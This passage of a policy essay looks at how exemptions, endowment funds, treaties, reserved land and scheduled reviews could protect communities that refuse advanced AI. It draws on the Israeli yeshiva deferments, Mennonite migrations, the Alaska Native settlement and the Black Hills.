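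Exemptions are the most likely to fail as more people use them. In 1948 Israel let about 400 full-time religious students defer military service. The government later removed the limit on their number, and about 63,000 men were eligible when the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the state had no legal basis for continuing to excuse them. The exemption took almost no soldiers from the army at first, but by 2024 it was one of the most bitter disputes in Israeli politics, and tens of thousands of families had built their lives around it. An exemption should specify from the start how many people it can cover before the terms change. For contagious disease, that number can be based on the herd-immunity threshold. For human driving, the danger rises steadily with the number of drivers, so the price of the exemption could rise too.

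### Promises that last

#### Endowments

Giving refusers money of their own makes them less dependent on later governments. To pay each person a fixed amount every year forever, a fund needs:

Fund per person = yearly payment ÷ (return − population growth)

The growth rate matters because each generation's money has to be spread across more people. For a payment of $10,000 a year:

| Return after inflation | Population growth | Fund per person | Fund for 421,200 people |
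|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | $250,000 | $105 billion |
| 4% | 3.1% (recent Amish growth) | $1.1 million | $468 billion |
| 10% | 3.1% | $145,000 | $61 billion |

If the population grows faster than the fund, no starting amount is enough. AI might raise returns to 10 percent or more and make the promise cheap to keep, but only if the fund owns shares in the AI economy. Some refusers would find that intolerable, as a pacifist might object to living on dividends from an arms company.

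Congress faced the problem of providing for later generations when it settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971. The settlement gave about $963 million and 44 million acres to corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Only people alive on 18 December 1971 received shares automatically. People born later had to inherit shares or rely on a corporation voting to include them.

#### Treaties

Few groups have more experience with government promises of exemption than the Mennonites. Russia granted them permanent freedom from military service in the late eighteenth century, then introduced general conscription in the 1870s, and about a third of them left for North America. Canada promised them their own schools, but the provinces controlled education and forced Mennonite children into English-language schools around the First World War. In the 1920s, several thousand Mennonites moved to Mexico after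 its president made them new promises, and they founded the colonies in Chihuahua.

Each promise protected a community for decades. When one failed, the Mennonites' best protection was being able to move to another country that wanted farmers. People who refuse advanced AI may not have that option if every country uses it and none needs farmers.

#### Reserved territory

In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $106 million in 1980, but they refused the money because they wanted the hills, and with interest it has grown to well over $1 billion. A reserve is most at risk when something valuable turns up inside it, and AI could make almost any land valuable by finding new uses for it. A treaty with several governments would help, as would giving refusers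 ownership of the land rather than permission to live on it, although the Sioux's treaty did not stop Congress from taking the Black Hills. A quiet zone or a no-contact rule gives even less protection, since the government can change it without taking anyone's property.

#### Scheduled review

A promise that nobody can change may become unreasonable, as when an exemption for 400 people comes to cover 63,000. But every review gives the stronger side a chance to take something back, and refusers will probably have less bargaining power each time. The observatory at Green Bank, for example, could not get its quiet zone today. Refusers would do well to settle as much as they can early and leave only the numbers for later.

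The parties could agree, for example, to count the refusers and measure the danger every ten years. The exemption would continue automatically unless the danger had passed a limit that both sides set at the start. A panel would decide whether it had, with refusers and adopters each choosing half the members and a judge from another country breaking ties. The panel could raise an insurance premium or require quarantine, but it couldn't reduce the refusers' land, their access to a human official or their members' right to leave. Adopters could change any of these only if the refusers agreed.
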